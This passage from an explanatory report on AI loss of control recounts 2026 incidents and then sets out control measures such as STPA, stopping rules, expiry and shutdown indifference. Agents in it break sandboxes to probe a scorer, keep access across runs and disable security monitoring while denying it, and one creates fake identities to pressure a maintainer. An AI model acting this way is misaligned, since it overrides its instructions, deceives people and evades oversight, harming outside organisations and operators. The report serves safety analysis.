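The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login details that users had exposed online. Early the next morning, the same agent got the company's servers to reveal files, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on them. About 700 agents eventually took part. In under 13 hours they went from running commands in one place to having administrator access to several groups of machines, according to OpenAI, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

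Early reports, including Fortune (2026) in July, gave the simpler explanation that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and judged that about 60 were mainly trying to understand the scorer, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. These figures are rough because METR's staff could not read so many long transcripts and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. On either account, the agents were pursuing the score OpenAI had told them to pursue.

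The agents also had good reason to know that the attack was not part of the task. They had been instructed to use only the specified flaw, and one agent reasoned that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. A third avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but continued to use stolen login details. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it.

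### How the attack ended

The attack had mostly died down before OpenAI knew about it. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. METR suspects an outside process ended their runs but does not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Three days later, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company did not know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

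On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged activity inside its own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they realised the two incidents were probably connected. By then agents had also gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Some of them ran on a different unreleased model. They had found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access.

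OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down everything running on the research model and closely related models. Six days later they found one more version and shut it down too.

In Sourbut's terms, the agents broke out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, but they did not make a full escape, because the models were still running on OpenAI's computers. They had no need to copy themselves, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test. But an agent's work could outlast its run. The agent that had started the main board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and more time, and the keys left in Artifactory helped later agents. This was close to infiltration, because ending an agent's run did not remove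 the access it had gained.

The agents directed most of their deception at the automated scorer, but occasionally they came closer to trying to influence people. One proposed a harmful change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocent description. Another considered e-mailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, worried that this would be manipulative, and asked the other agents for permission first.

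### Three other cases

Simonnet's *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test runs after the news about Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests dating back to April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

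A setup error had left these tests connected to the Internet, so the models broke into outside systems without having to escape their test environment. In a statement quoted by Interos, Anthropic said that Claude had neither copied itself out nor deliberately tried to escape. The models were working on the tasks they had been given. Anthropic could have ended the runs at any time, but it did not know there was a reason to. Ending a run would also not have removed the package from other people's machines.

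The UK's AISI had deliberately given its agents Internet access. Across 122 runs with seven models, it found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, according to Scientific American. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, it tried to get malware into a real software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

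This agent tried to deceive a real person, whereas the blackmail experiment described earlier took place in an invented company. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, though the agent was still pursuing its assigned goal. Some agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could use, but AISI did not report that any agent had copied itself.

AISI could end the runs, but changing the model's behaviour was harder. In a review published in October, Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The model continued the attack even after Anthropic told it that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real developers.

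In a December 2025 paper, a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba described an experimental agent that mined cryptocurrency on the team's training servers and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. Nobody had prompted it to do either, according to a passage quoted in PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026). The team noticed because its security system flagged unusual traffic, which the team first took for an ordinary break-in.

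This is the only one of the four cases in which the agent's actions had no obvious connection to its task. The agent may have been pursuing money and computing power as a means to other goals, or it may have learned by trial and error to run commands that served no further plan. There is no sign that it copied itself or tried to influence anyone, and it ran on servers the team controlled. PJ Media relies partly on second-hand reporting, so this case is weaker evidence than the others.

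### Incidents outside hacking tests

Companies disclosed many more incidents in the following months. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected their systems, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. In October, it disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

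Some later cases happened during ordinary work. On 3 October, an OpenAI coding agent that had been told not to send messages in a workplace chat app took this as permission to turn off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, while copying code, another agent removed a tool that monitored its activity, then told the programmer that it had not. tv3.lt's *DI agentai išjungė saugumo stebėseną* reports that OpenAI was still trying to work out whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or had some tendency to avoid oversight. Such a tendency would be more serious than cheating on a test, because it would make it harder for the operator to notice any other problem.

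On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing e-mail to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI suspected that this behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read.

An Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a place in a full fitness class, and the assistant hacked the booking system, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026).

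Other incidents are weak evidence about an agent's aims. In July, Anthropic told a small Claude model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder, which the site marked as spam. The vague instruction is enough to explain why the model submitted the tip.

### A warning or a security failure?

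Many security specialists disputed that OpenAI's agents had gone rogue. The computer scientist Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agents had not really run amok. Bitdefender, a security company, blamed OpenAI for failing to isolate its tests properly. An expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* blamed careless engineers and described the incident as "a system doing exactly what it was told to do".

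One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. Stuart Russell said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and that OpenAI had lost a large part of its computing infrastructure to the agents.

OpenAI's security failures included giving the agents a shared store and shared login details, and letting the test continue after an alert. OpenAI found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure in ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and supporting software from ChatGPT. Its customers would therefore have been much less likely than its testers to see this behaviour.

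Poor security gave the agents the opportunity, but it doesn't explain why so many of them took it. Their instructions ruled out other ways of getting the flag, so they weren't doing exactly what they were told. One of AISI's agents invented people to deceive a maintainer, and a mistaken network setting can't explain that, because AISI had chosen to give its agents Internet access. According to 80,000 Hours, METR had already catalogued 44 incidents in which agents knowingly overstepped their instructions in May, before the attack on Hugging Face.

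The word "rogue" is still misleading if it suggests that the agents wanted freedom or meant harm. Like the coin-collecting agent, they had become good at pursuing something other than what their builder wanted. Better isolation would make such agents less dangerous but would not change what they had learned to pursue.

Whether OpenAI lost control depends on the definition. It failed the practical test of being able to direct, modify and shut down a program, because for several days it was not directing the agents and did not know that it needed to stop them. The incident does not meet the narrower definition used by Bengio and colleagues, because OpenAI regained control within weeks and at a cost it could afford.

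### What the pauses and the delays show

The companies could still intervene. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. By then, the two companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*, citing Axios. OpenAI also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

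These decisions were expensive, and no agent is known to have prevented any of them. They are good evidence that the companies could still stop their systems and were sometimes willing to, but weaker evidence that the companies had fixed the problem. On 20 September, weeks after training had resumed, another OpenAI agent got around Internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

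A company also has to know about a problem before it can pause anything. *Look at Them, Dancing*, a newsletter essay, compares how long the operators took to notice:

| Incident | What alerted the operator | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | Its own checks | 12 hours after the test ended |
| Hugging Face attack | An alert about other activity | About a week |
| Anthropic's tests | News of the Hugging Face attack | About three months for the earliest |

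AISI expected its agents to use the Internet, which may be why it was watching what they did there. OpenAI and Anthropic believed their agents were offline. OpenAI had also seen warning signs weeks before the attack, and it now accepts that some of them could have led it to act earlier.

The delays did limited damage partly because the agents were not copying themselves onto other people's computers. If one had started to do so at the slow rate considered earlier, doubling every five days, there would have been two or three copies after a week, and the operator might have been able to find them. After three months, the delay in Anthropic's earliest case, there would have been more than enough copies to fill a large network of hijacked devices.

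## How can builders keep the ability to stop or change a system?

In the incidents of 2026, companies could switch off their agents, but some took months to learn that they had a reason to do so. Besides having an off switch, the operator has to see what the system is doing, decide in time that something is wrong, and be able to manage without the system. The builder can make all of this easier by taking care over what the system learns to pursue.

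### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out how a control loop could fail before it does. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for industries such as aviation. Many older methods trace an accident to a broken part, but STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed and the parts interact badly. It has four steps:

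1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who controls what and what information comes back to them.
3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe. Someone might fail to take it when it is necessary, take it when it does harm, take it too early or too late, or keep it up for the wrong length of time.
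4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action, then write a constraint to prevent it.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues adapted the method to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). They asked how an advanced system could make each part of the control loop fail. For example, the person in charge may underestimate what the system can do, or the system may reject a stop command by treating the sender as an impostor. They covered only a simple loop with human controllers and left out groups of interacting agents and systems that modify themselves.

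Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) found that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. That is a good reason to try STPA, but not evidence that firms using it lose control less often. The results also depend on who does the analysis. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, and warns that other analysts would plausibly have found a different set of hazards.

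### A billing agent that renews its own contracts

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to send invoices and answer customers' questions about them. The agent rents the servers it runs on and renews the contracts itself. Every month it sends the finance manager a report on how much money it has saved.

The aim is to keep the firm from losing its money, its customers' money, or its ability to change how it bills. One hazard is that the agent keeps running when it costs more than it saves. The finance manager controls the agent and relies on its report to decide whether to keep it. Drawing this control loop reveals two problems before anything has gone wrong. The agent supplies the only measure of its own success, and it controls the contracts that keep it running.

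According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a full description of an unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type (how the action is unsafe), the action, the context and the resulting hazard. Here, the finance manager (controller) fails to give (type) the order to stop (action) when the agent costs more than it saves (context), so the agent keeps running at a loss (hazard). The table lists a shorter version of this unsafe control action and four others.

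| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The manager does not stop the agent when it costs more than it saves | The agent's report is her only evidence | Accounts staff calculate savings from bank and payroll records |
| The agent renews a server contract the firm no longer needs | It can sign contracts, and it needs servers to send bills | Each contract ends unless a named person renews it |
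| The manager stops the agent weeks after it began sending wrong invoices | Complaints go to the agent's mailbox | Complaints go to a person, and invoicing pauses if customers dispute too many bills |
| The manager stops the agent just before invoices are due, and nobody else can send them | The clerks have left or are out of practice | Staff regularly send a batch without the agent |
| The manager ends the shutdown while a copy is still running | She does not know the agent rented a second server | The firm keeps a list of copies and checks it against server bills |

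Each of these failures can happen even if the agent does not value its own survival. An agent told to send bills on time has a reason to renew its servers, and an unintentional error could inflate its savings.

### Observing: independent measures and an inventory

Suppose the agent costs $12,000 a month and reports savings of $30,000. Payroll records show that the firm saves $9,000 in wages, but it also pays $4,000 in refunds for wrong invoices. The net saving is $5,000, so the firm loses $7,000 a month while the agent's report implies a gain of $18,000. The agent might be counting every question it answers as half an hour of a clerk's time, including questions about its own mistakes.

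Checking one agent's report with another agent may not help. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes four AI agents that tried to organise an event together in 2025. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

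Bank records are a better check because the agent doesn't write them, but they would not show that a customer had overpaid without noticing.

The operator also needs an inventory of every running copy, with the machine it runs on and the person responsible for it. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each copy its own identity, because when copies share a login, the records don't show which one did what. The operator should compare the inventory with server bills and network traffic to find unregistered copies.

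Even a well-resourced company can miss one, as OpenAI did when it shut down its research model after the Hugging Face attack. Tracing owners is harder when agents belong to many people. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

### Deciding: stopping rules

Accurate figures help only if someone acts on them. Barrett and colleagues describe operators who know they should stop a system but won't, because they depend on its revenue, need it for their daily work or have staked their reputations on it. Operators can set a stopping rule before those pressures build up. The billing firm could agree before launch to stop the agent if its checked savings fell below its cost for two months in a row, or if customers disputed more than 2 per cent of invoices in a week. An internal auditor whose pay and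 budget don't depend on the agent could apply the rule.

A rule covers only the problems its writers thought of. None of OpenAI's required tests measured sycophancy, for example, so its testers' unease about GPT-4o triggered no rule. Someone therefore needs the authority to stop a system on suspicion alone. But an independent auditor, who gains nothing from the agent, may understand it less well and stop it too readily.

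The firm can also weaken the rule later. Barrett and colleagues warn that organisations may relax safeguards after a period without accidents, mistaking luck for safety. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure each month still has a 54 per cent chance of having none in its first year.

Carlucci and colleagues searched AI companies' published safety frameworks and the law for arrangements to stop a system. They found nobody named as having the power to pause or restrict an internal system. They found a named role that could expand a system's deployment, but none that could reduce it. Companies may well have given people these powers without saying so publicly, but outsiders cannot check whether they have, or whether those people would lose money by using them.

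### Intervening: expiry, limits and fallback

If an agent's permission to run expires, the agent stops unless someone renews it. For instance, the firm's hosting company could shut down the billing agent's server every seven days unless the finance manager renewed the permission. If everybody forgot about the agent, it would run for another week at most.

Renewal takes people's time. If a company has 500 agents and a proper check takes five minutes, daily renewal requires about 42 hours of work a day. Weekly renewal requires about eight hours each working day, but a forgotten agent can run for longer. Reid and colleagues warn that people who face repeated requests start to approve them by reflex. They suggest planting known errors among the requests to see how many the reviewers catch.

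Expiry must also be outside the agent's control. An agent that can sign its own contracts can rent another server before the first one shuts down, and expiry would not affect a copy on somebody else's machine.

Limits on copying and spending reduce the damage an agent can do before anyone notices a problem. With a limit of $500 a day, an agent that goes wrong for two weeks can spend no more than $7,000. But if the limit applies to each copy separately, 20 copies can spend $10,000 a day. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend limits on the number of agents and on their cumulative spending. The bank and the hosting company should enforce these limits, since an agent might change a setting it can reach. Spending limits don't prevent an agent from using stolen computing power.

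Automatic limits are particularly important when an agent acts faster than people can respond, which is a case of Ashby's law of requisite variety. Carlucci and colleagues raise concerns that include a 30-minute delay in monitoring. In that time, an agent trading at the rate of Knight Capital's router, about 1,500 trades a second, could make about 2.7 million trades.

An agent may also have started other agents to do part of its work. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent pass a shutdown signal to every agent it started, with time limits in case the signal misses one. Like the emergency stop at Xerox, the signal works only on copies that it can reach and that still respond.

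Finally, the operator needs a way to work without the system. A rehearsed fallback slows lock-in by making the system easier to leave, and it makes people less afraid to switch it off. Suppose a firm's fallback is three clerks who can each send 60 invoices a day. If the firm sends 1,800 invoices a month, they can finish in ten working days. If it grows to 9,000 a month, they need 50 working days and the fallback no longer works, even though nobody has changed it. A rehearsal with a small batch would not reveal this, so the firm has to practise at close to its current volume.

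### Goals: what may train the system

Builders can keep some kinds of feedback out of training. The billing firm should not train its agent on the savings the agent reports or on whether the manager renews it, because both would reward persuasive reports. Training on approval ratings caused a similar problem in GPT-4o.

Reid and colleagues also advise against using scores from safety monitors to train agents. An agent that earns more reward when the monitor raises no alarm may learn to hide its behaviour, much as Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to pass his test. The drawback is that the builder loses a direct way to correct what the monitor finds. Some of the risk also remains, because a developer who keeps adjusting a model until the alarms stop may make it better at hiding its behaviour.

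### Can an agent be indifferent to being stopped?

A more ambitious approach is to design an agent that gains nothing by avoiding shutdown. The agent in the earlier calculation earned 1 unit per step, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 5 per cent chance of being stopped after each step. It could gain about 83 units by disabling its off switch.

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy in 2010. When the operator stops the agent, the agent receives a payment equal to the reward it would otherwise have expected, which in this case is 100 units. The value of running with a working switch is then:

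V = 1 + 0.99 × (0.95V + 0.05 × 100)

This gives V = 100, exactly what the agent would expect if nobody could stop it. Disabling the switch gains it nothing.

The compensating reward has to be set correctly, however. At 110 units, the agent would do best to provoke the operator into stopping it, and at 90 it would still gain by preventing a stop. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Armstrong and colleagues also pointed out that an agent indifferent to its off switch has no reason to maintain it. The agent would not give up even a little reward to repair a broken switch, and it might build a helper program that had no off switch.

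In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a robot that is unsure whether its plan is good for a person. The robot benefits from letting her stop it, because she will do so only if the plan is bad. The benefit shrinks as the robot becomes more certain of what she wants, or if she often makes mistakes.

Elliott Thornley, who proved the shutdown theorem discussed earlier, has proposed training agents to have no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time, while still preferring good work to bad. He and his colleagues reported in 2024 that simple agents in small grid worlds could learn something close to this. Those agents were far simpler than a language model with access to a company's servers. Builders also cannot simply add Armstrong's compensating reward to such a model, because it has no explicit reward for staying on. They would have to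 train it to behave as if it were indifferent to shutdown, and that behavior might not hold outside training.

### Warning signs

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to give warning of attacks. They propose watching for seven indicators:

- *Scheming*: covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply.
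- *Manipulation*: finding and exploiting people who are easy to influence.
- *Deception*: leading people to believe something false.
- *Self-preservation*: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- *Unauthorised resource acquisition*: obtaining access, money or computing power without permission.
- *Goal misgeneralisation*: competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations.
- *Drift*: gradually losing safe behaviour after release.

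A scale from 0 to 5 combines these signs into a warning level. At Level 1, the signs have appeared only in research. At Level 3, incidents in ordinary use show consistent patterns, and at Level 5, controls have failed and harm is widespread.

Most of the evidence behind the indicators comes from experiments, including Palisade's shutdown tests and the study of chatbots that learned to target susceptible users. In the clearest incident outside the laboratory, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database in 2025. It also created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that nobody could undo the deletion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues interpret this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. The incident shows what the assistant did more clearly than why, since language models often invent data and give wrong answers without planning to conceal anything. Writing before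 the attack on Hugging Face, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledged that there was not yet hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control, and they took no position on the current warning level.

The scale is also hard to apply because it is unclear how many of the Level 4 criteria must be met. They include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' own reading, the deleted database case meets the last three. If any one criterion is enough, the world reached Level 4, one step below an emergency, in 2025 because of a single coding assistant.

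The indicators are more useful as a checklist for a particular system, with a response attached to each. For instance, if the billing agent rented a server that was not in the inventory, the firm could suspend the agent's spending the same day.

### Emergency response

Somani and colleagues found that AI companies had set no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They propose that developers decide in advance how to escalate a warning, practise regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also propose that governments agree with developers on what counts as loss of control, track computing resources, consider making incident reports mandatory, and protect employees who report problems.

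OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports the concern about escalation. A clear threshold might have stopped ExploitGym after the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

That is better evidence of the problem than of the remedy, because staff can still misjudge whether an alert has crossed a threshold. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

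### When the copies are on other people's machines

If copies of the billing agent spread to other people's computers, the firm can close its own accounts and warn the owners, but it can't lawfully break in to delete the copies. Others then have to cut off something the copies need. The company that hosts their model can close the accounts the copies use, server companies can suspend machines, and Internet providers can quarantine customers whose computers are infected.

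Reid and colleagues point out that nobody has the authority to enforce a shutdown across all these parties. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading in an emergency, but an equivalent for AI agents would have to work across companies with no common forum. It is also unclear what legal protection a company would have if it halted a service that others were using.

Digital credentials help only partly. Without a central issuer, there is no reliable way to tell everyone that an agent's credential has been revoked. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this problem but are awkward for agents that run for months. Neither revocation nor expiry stops a copy that uses stolen login details.

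After the Morris worm, the US Defense Department's research agency funded an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University to help sites share warnings and repairs. A similar centre could improve coordination by keeping up-to-date contacts at hosting companies and model providers. Governments would still have to decide who could order a shutdown and who would pay for a mistaken one.

### Will competition make firms drop these safeguards?

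Many of these measures cost money or slow a system down, and a firm that adopts them may lose business to one that doesn't. Barrett and colleagues expect some companies and countries to relax safeguards for this reason.

A firm's reason to keep a safeguard depends on what it costs and who would suffer without it. Spending limits are cheap and protect the firm's own money. Fallback staff are harder to justify. Suppose they cost a billing firm $60,000 a year, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance of a failure that would cost the firm $500,000 without them. The firm's expected loss is $25,000 a year, so it saves money by letting the staff go. If the same failure would also cost customers $1 million, the total expected loss is $75,000 a year, and the staff are worth keeping overall.

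Making a billing firm liable for its customers' losses would give it a reason to keep a fallback. A rule requiring every billing firm to have one would also work, and no competitor could then undercut the firm by ignoring the rule. Liability is weaker when the damage exceeds what a firm can pay, or when nobody can trace a copy to its owner. Rules require agreement, which is difficult between countries that accept different levels of risk.

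Companies sometimes pause valuable work despite competitive pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026, although this was after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. It is harder to maintain a safeguard when nothing has gone wrong for years.
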